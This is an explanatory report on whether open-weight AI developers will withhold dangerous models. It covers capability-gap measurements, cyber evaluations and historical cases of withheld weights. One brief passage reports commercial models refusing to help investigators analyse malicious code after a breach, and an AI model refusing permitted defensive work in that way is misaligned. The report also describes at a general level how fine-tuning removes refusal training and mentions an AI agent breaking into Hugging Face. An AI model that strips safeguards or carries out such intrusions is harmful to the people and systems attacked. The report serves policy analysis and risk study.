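# Whether open-weight developers will withhold AI models once their capabilities become dangerous

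## What is an open-weight release, and what counts as withholding one?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and outsiders reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

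During that lag, anyone who wants to use the strongest available model for a cyberattack has to go through a company that can monitor them, refuse requests and cut off access. The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could prepare before the public got it. The lag could grow if developers who normally publish their weights stop doing so once a model is dangerous enough, but it is unclear whether they will, and for long enough to matter.

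### What a download leaves behind

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of words of text, until the output is useful. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Anyone with the model's files and enough hardware can run it.

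With a closed model, the user's text goes to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The provider can therefore filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse across many conversations, check who its customers are and close accounts. Companies frequently disable accounts they find engaging in criminal activity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These are all service-side safeguards, meaning they run on machines the provider controls and depend on that control.

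A download includes none of that control. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any safety tool that sits outside the model. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests remains, but it is weak protection because fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, can remove it. A small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can have the model itself write them, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Removing safeguards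 once took time and expertise, but Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that it had become far more accessible within months.

So a developer that wants to know how dangerous a release would be has to test the model as a downloader would have it, without the safeguards of the online service. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted this rule in a policy summary dated 3 December 2026, which treats weights and the online service as separate channels and requires such tests for every model meant for open release. The policy's standing is uncertain, because the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported a day later, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The American start-up Thinking Machines went further with its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its staff fine-tuned versions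 to comply with harmful requests and then measured what those versions could do.

Closed models differ from open-weight ones in degree, since users get around the safeguards on closed services too, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its refusals. But a provider that notices this can revoke access. The largest open-weight models are somewhat harder to misuse because they need expensive machines to run and more expertise to retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that this barrier is incomplete, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the modified version for ordinary users to download.

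Losing filters does not always reduce safety, either. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

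### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people had already downloaded. Removing the files from a hosting site makes a model harder to find, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

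Copies of a released model persist, and later users can make them more capable than they were at release. They can train the model on new data, connect it to new tools, or build better software around it so that it acts as an agent. A safety test from the week of release may therefore understate what people can do with the same weights a year later. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, and setting thresholds (the capability levels at which a developer must decide differently) lower than for a closed model.

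A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. If it waits three months and learns that the model is harmless, it has lost three months of the benefits, whereas if it releases the model immediately and then learns that it is dangerous, it can do little about it. Thinking Machines also argues for patience because a model that is too risky today can become less so as defences improve. But researchers, small companies and defenders go without the model in the meantime, and waiting protects very little if an equally capable open-weight model is already available.

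### Open weights and open source

People often loosely call these models "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code, so that others can study, change and rebuild it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Most prominent releases don't include all three. Mozilla examined sixteen and found that none included the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

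Licences also vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires larger businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement. These terms matter to companies that follow the law, but they do not stop someone who already intends to commit a crime, so the relevant question for misuse is whether outsiders can download the weights.

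In late 2026, the main developers releasing open-weight models are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM) and MiniMax. American developers that do so include Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) adds Thinking Machines and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to the American group.

### Five meanings of withholding

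A developer that hesitates to publish a model's weights has more options than yes and no.

A developer can decide never to release a model's weights. Outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from a long delay, and if the developer keeps quiet about the model, they may not know it exists. Published rules rarely call for withholding a model permanently. Even for models in the "red zone", the most dangerous category, the framework by Tse and colleagues prescribes suspending or postponing release pending a new evaluation.

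A developer can delay releasing the weights. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. That account comes from the framework Z.AI co-wrote, so it is partly the company's own. Delays can be very short. Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small in mid-July 2026 and said the weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). By the end of the month, the company was describing the model as released.

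A developer can release the weights of a weaker model and withhold those of a stronger one in the same family. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

A developer can release a version of the model without the dangerous knowledge. The most promising method is to filter hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but they also report that a filter was ineffective on gpt-oss. The method is less obviously suited to hacking, because attack and defence require overlapping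 skills.

A developer can instead offer the model only as a service. Meta did this in April 2026 with the original Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as Meta's first AI model without open weights. The public can use such a model, and can sometimes fine-tune it on the provider's servers, but the provider keeps its safeguards in place. The model is closed even if its developer has released open models before.

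Developers combine these options, and service-only access often turns out to be a delay because the developer later releases the weights. The options also have different effects on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Delay and service-only access postpone the release of all the model's capabilities. Releasing a weaker sibling brings open-weight models only up to that sibling's level. A filtered version could close the lag in programming or mathematics but leave it unchanged in biology. It is therefore more useful to measure the lag for each capability, especially the dangerous ones, than to measure a single overall lag.

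### Catch-up time and withholding time

Call the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given level the closed-to-open gap, or simply the gap. It has two parts:

gap = catch-up time + withholding time

The gap between a closed model's appearance and the release of an open-weight model that matches it consists of catch-up time and withholding time. Catch-up time lasts until an open-weight developer has trained a matching model, and withholding time lasts from then until the developer publishes the weights. If a closed model appears in January, and an open-weight developer matches it in June but doesn't release the weights until October, the nine-month gap consists of five months of catch-up and four months of withholding.

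Now suppose that catching up takes only two months, perhaps because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the developer still waits four months, the weights come out in July and the gap shrinks to six months. To keep the gap at nine months, the developer has to wait seven.

| Case | Developer matches the closed model | Weights come out | Catch-up time | Withholding time | Gap |
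|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | June | October | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| Faster catch-up, same wait | March | July | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Faster catch-up, longer wait | March | October | 2 months | 7 months | 9 months |

The gap lengthens only if withholding time grows by more than catch-up time falls. A developer can therefore become more careful and still leave defenders with less time than before. For example, if catch-up time drops from five months to two and a developer that never used to wait starts waiting two months, the gap shrinks from five months to four.

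Faster catch-up can do only limited harm. Catch-up time cannot exceed the whole gap, so if the gap today is about four months, catch-up time can fall by at most about four months before open-weight developers draw level. Even in that extreme case, waiting an additional four months before release would offset the change. A company could plausibly hold back a model for that long, though it is much longer than the roughly two weeks that Inkling-Small took.

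Outsiders can usually date the closed model's launch and the publication of the weights. They seldom know when the open-weight developer finished training. A gap of four months could consist of four months of catching up and no waiting, or of one month of catching up and three of waiting, and the two cases would suggest quite different futures. When a developer opens an API before it publishes the weights, the interval between the two gives a minimum for withholding time. Some of that interval will be routine testing and packaging that would happen with a harmless model too. (With several open-weight developers, the first to release a model of the given level ends the gap for everyone, which makes matters worse.)

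### Holding back for safety and holding back for profit

The question is whether developers withhold weights for longer as models become more dangerous, and whether the extra time is enough to offset faster catch-up. Examples of withholding do not by themselves answer this, because companies also withhold weights to make money. A developer can charge more for access if nobody else can run its model. Withholding for profit lengthens the gap just as a safety delay does, but there is no particular reason for it to increase as models become more dangerous.

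Meta's changes of course in 2026 show the difference. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* explains the closed release in April as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributes the return to open weights in August to the rising cost of running AI models and customers' wish to control their own. If that reading is right, Meta withheld weights for commercial reasons and went back to releasing them while models were becoming more capable. Other companies may have commercial reasons to release weights from the start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after publishing its weights.

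Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because the most capable models tend to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous. Publishing smaller models while selling access to the best one is consistent with either motive. Better evidence of a safety motive would be a rule that the developer wrote down before it had the model, a test result that triggered the delay, or the removal of hazardous biology from an otherwise complete model, which is hard to explain as a way of earning money. Fear of lawsuits or regulators is a commercial motive, but it should grow with danger, so it belongs with safety for predicting the gap.

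GLM-5.3 is a mixed case by this standard. Z.AI cited misuse as its reason for the delay and gave security partners access first, which fits a safety delay. But it also opened its API before it published the weights, which a company that only wanted a few weeks of exclusive sales would also have done.

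## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and is the gap changing?

On the most widely used indices, the best open-weight models reach a given level of general ability three to four months after the best closed ones. Most recent estimates of the gap in hacking ability fall between four and seven months. The general gap has changed little since late 2025, while the hacking gap has shrunk. But these numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests, and US government evaluators have found general gaps of six to eight months.

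### How to date a match

To measure the gap, evaluators take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that was at least as capable, and count the time between the two releases. The hard part is deciding how to compare the models' capabilities.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare the dates of open and closed models that score about the same on one test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gives each model 70 hacking exercises and five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. This method stops working once models get nearly everything right. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation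 (CAISI), reported that GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of competition mathematics problems, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. Matching dates on that test would suggest that there was no gap.

A combined index merges many tests into one score. CAISI's version borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students. CAISI (2026) set out the method when it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

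p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A program then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

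The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.1 (149.7, November 2025) scored slightly lower. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a gap of five months.

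That result is fragile because Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 1.6 points lower, the match would be GPT-5 and the gap would exceed eight months. If it were two points higher, the match would be GPT-5.2, from December, and the gap would be a little over four months. Averages over several models are more informative than any one of these calculations.

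Another method compares models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long researchers estimate the task takes a human expert. One study of hacking added 291 tasks with time estimates from ten security professionals, according to a copy of the Import AI newsletter on 4o4-ai. The best closed models of early 2026 managed tasks of a little over three hours, and Z.AI's GLM-5 trailed them by 5.7 months. Task lengths at the frontier have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so GLM-5 should manage tasks about half as long. The estimate for a model depends on how much text it may generate while it works. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger allowance on the tasks it had failed, its estimate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

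### The latest estimates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure, measuring how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. The newest figures for hacking come from Barry's October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026.

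| Source and date | Open-weight model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
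| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months, from June to November |

Epoch's average gap widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May. Raschka's 93 days would bring it back to about three, but a single model on a different comparison is weak evidence of a trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro does seem unusually close to the frontier. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it got 55 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Other open-weight developers are further back. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

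Even a single index can give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, for which Tech Jack Solutions reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11. But Epoch AI also estimates that the closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The estimates probably differ partly because closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model can match a fairly recent closed model and still score far below the newest one.

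The trend is clearer in cybersecurity. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December it concluded that the gap "has broadly held", and nobody has measured an increase.

Evaluators disagree about whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch's figures suggest that they do, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2's lag varied with the kind of hacking. It was four months on short exercises and almost seven on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations.

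There seems to be no comparable public estimate, in months, of the gap in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but a model's willingness to answer is weak evidence of how much it knows. On FrontierScience, a benchmark of hard physics, chemistry and biology questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. That difference is modest, but the questions don't test whether someone could make a pathogen. These results don't justify assuming that the biology gap is also four to seven months.

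### Two biases

Public scores tend to make open-weight models look better than they are. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results and included some that were never public, found V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Public and private results can differ partly because developers can tune their models to well-known tests or train on the questions by accident. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 74% and Opus 4.6 at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, but at 44% and 60% on PortBench, which CAISI built itself and keeps private.

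Estimates of the gap differ even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over half of CAISI's estimate.

Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also limited all models to the same amount of text, although open-weight models are cheaper to run. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford nearly twice as many attempts with the open-weight model.

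The second bias is that closed developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch suggested the true lag may therefore exceed its four-month estimate. The lag in the race between developers should be measured from when a closed developer finished its model, but defenders, such as a hospital's security team, can only start preparing with the model once they can use it.

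### How long Mythos stayed ahead

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to give defenders time, is a useful test case. Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected American organisations.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant gains on attacks with many steps. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence for Epoch in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki,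 found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Anthropic's lead over other closed models was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it scored 71.4% on the same expert exercises, within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's score. Anyone with an OpenAI account could then use comparable capabilities, subject to the safeguards on OpenAI's service.

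Open-weight developers took longer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while its weights were still unpublished. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the best models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. GLM-5.3 followed in August. If it trails closed models by Barry's six to seven months, it matches the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos.

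AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with better defences than The Last Ones. The two performed comparably, and AISI called Kimi the first open-weight model at this level. AIAIAI.FYI reports in *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that on Doing Life, a small company network, Kimi finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither finished the hardest network. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offers it, refused nothing and cost about $42 per successful attack. Moonshot had said it cut hacking data before releasing the model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking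 skills*.

Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the Preview, the restriction and the safeguards gave defenders at most seven months before similar abilities could be downloaded. Three successes against two in ten tries can't show that the models are exactly equal, and the comparison covers only attacks on networks. The gap could be longer for writing exploits, where Kimi K3 fell furthest short.

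### What makes catching up faster or slower

Closed developers generally train with far more computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, while xAI used about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many, to train Grok 4, a closed model. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. More computing power helps a developer reach a given level of capability first, but a follower can reach the same level with much less.

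American export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. Nobody can observe the same companies without the controls, so it is hard to say how many months they add to the gap. The controls do not slow American open-weight developers such as Meta. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta's Muse Spark Open was still behind the best Chinese models in October.

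Followers save computing power partly by learning from others. Published papers let them skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and open weights give them a finished model to build on. They can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage, training the base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2.

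The most disputed shortcut is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment, and the suggestion is unproven. If the researchers are right, Z.AI had less than two months to train on GPT-5.5's answers before releasing GLM-5.2.

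On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. It is unclear how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who considered it the main cause, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

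Distillation works only on answers that the trailing developer can get. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit writing, perhaps because there are few exploits to copy if closed services refuse to write them. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview offers even fewer. If this explanation is right, closed developers' safeguards lengthen the gap in dangerous skills as well as limiting misuse directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results a few months later suggest that any such effect doesn't last long.

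Closed laboratories may also be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluator METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of the company's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the error on its own code, so the result doesn't translate directly into hacking or biology skills. But followers could fall further behind if AI is increasingly doing the research at closed laboratories and those laboratories keep their best models to themselves. Followers could offset some of this by using AI for their own research, including the closed models on sale.

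### A longer gap without any caution

Because the gap includes catch-up time, it can grow even if no developer holds back a model. Suppose an open-weight developer always stays four months behind the usual trend and publishes each model the day it is finished. If a closed developer then releases a model seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch estimated for Mythos Preview, the open-weight developer will take eleven months to match it, despite withholding nothing. The gap would also grow if export controls became more effective or closed services became better at blocking distillation.

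The Kimi K3.1 Pro case gives a rough idea of how much of the current lag comes from withholding and how much from catching up. Moonshot opened its API on 23 October and published the weights within two weeks. Outsiders can therefore attribute less than two weeks of the roughly five months between Mythos 5 and a downloadable match to withholding. The rest was catch-up time, unless Moonshot had finished the model well before October without announcing it.

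## Has any developer withheld weights because of danger?

Several developers have withheld weights because of danger, beginning with OpenAI in 2019. But most of the delays they attributed to danger ended within nine months, and the dangers were mainly fake text and cloned voices, which are less serious than help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers have also withheld weights because they hadn't finished testing or, probably, because a model was still commercially valuable.

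### GPT-2 and the groups that followed OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Its staff worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abuse. They knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

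In May OpenAI switched to a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

During the wait, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers, including a team at the Middlebury Institute, which showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. OpenAI still released the full model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and because people surveyed by Cornell researchers found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10).

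That reasoning can fail if a developer compares each version only with the one before. Every step can look small, and the developer may end up publishing a model that it would have refused to publish all at once. The evidence about misuse also came mostly from the smaller versions, because the public didn't yet have the full one.

The behaviour of other groups is more relevant to whether the gap can lengthen. OpenAI reported in its six-month review that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face chose not to release the large GPT-2 model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of their own text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. So for about six months, several groups that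 probably could have released a full-size model chose not to, although no law required them to withhold it. This ended some time between August and November, when others released language models larger than GPT-2.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Concern about danger still explains the decision better than profit does, since OpenAI wasn't selling access to GPT-2 and eventually gave the weights away. OpenAI offered access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, and from then on it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep weights private.

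### LLaMA and the limits of vetting

In February 2023, Meta let only approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models of up to 65 billion parameters. It reviewed applications case by case and used a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers, according to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg through the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked whether the company had considered giving researchers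 access through an API instead.

LLaMA is weak evidence about withholding because Meta was already giving the weights to vetted recipients, any of whom could leak them. If misuse was Meta's main worry, the leak didn't make the company more careful. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a stronger successor, for anyone to download and for commercial use as well as research.

### Cloned voices

Developers have been most consistent about withholding voice-cloning models. Ten days after the senators' letter, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could match someone's voice from two seconds of audio. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) cites "the potential risks of misuse" as the reason for withholding the model and its code. Meta instead published a research paper and audio samples, and described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that Microsoft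 had withheld its own voice model, VALL-E, for the same reason.

Danger is the best explanation for Meta's decision to withhold the Voicebox weights. Meta was about to give away its best language models, so it had no general policy of keeping valuable work to itself. It doesn't seem to have published the Voicebox weights since. According to Meta (2023), it offered the successor, Audiobox, through an online demonstration and invited researchers to apply for grants to study its safety. The demonstration was gone by February 2026.

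One developer withheld voice cloning, but people can now run it on their own computers. In July 2025 the French laboratory Kyutai published a speech model that could copy a voice from a ten-second sample, but left out the component that does the copying. Kyutai (2025) said it did this to prevent abuse, and supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead. Six months later it released a smaller model, Pocket TTS, which can clone a voice from any audio sample when run locally, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access gate, but OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offers an ungated copy of the English weights.

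Microsoft released VibeVoice, which generates long spoken conversations, on 25 August 2025. On 4 September it deleted the 7-billion-parameter version and took down the code because people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent (Microsoft, 2025). In an earlier version of its statement, preserved with a user's backup on PyPI (2025), an index of Python software, Microsoft promised to keep the code offline until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It's hard to see how a developer could ever be confident of that once the weights are public, and the same user had already copied the models. Microsoft still offered a 1.5-billion-parameter version on its *VibeVoice* page in 2026.

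Developers have withheld voice cloning probably because the harm is easy to picture, since a fraudster can phone someone in a relative's voice, and because they lose little by withholding it. Kyutai could publish a useful speech model without cloning, but a developer can't so easily publish a good programming model without the skills that help with hacking.

### Missing tests

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it kept back one of the four sizes it had trained. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say in a footnote to *Llama 2* that Meta was delaying the 34-billion-parameter model "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find harmful behaviour.

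Meta can't have withheld the 34-billion-parameter model for being too capable, because it immediately released the 70-billion model, which did better on every group of benchmarks in the paper. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion model scored 68.9 and the 34-billion model 62.6. In mathematics the 34-billion model did worse than even the 13-billion one, at 24.2 against 28.7. Withholding it therefore had practically no effect on what the public could do. Meta may really have run out of time, but with a stronger model already public it had little reason to finish the work. LLM Reference's *Llama 2 34B (Unreleased)* still lists the model as unreleased in 2026.

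In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours because it had not undergone a required safety test. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, and the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" the test, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*. Several people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*. The hosting company OctoAI kept offering it and published its own toxicity test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

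Nobody had found WizardLM-2 to be dangerous. The board tests for things like violent or disturbing content, and the model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, whose weights were already public. The case does show that a large company had a binding rule against untested releases, and that the rule failed when someone briefly forgot it.

### Waiting until a model is old

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has released weights on a different principle, opening the previous generation once a newer one is stable, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). It released Grok 1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk called Grok 2.5 "our best model last year" and promised Grok 3 in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. He repeated the promise in February 2026. Grok 3 was still closed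 in late July, 17 months after its launch, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, from the small news site 0dev.

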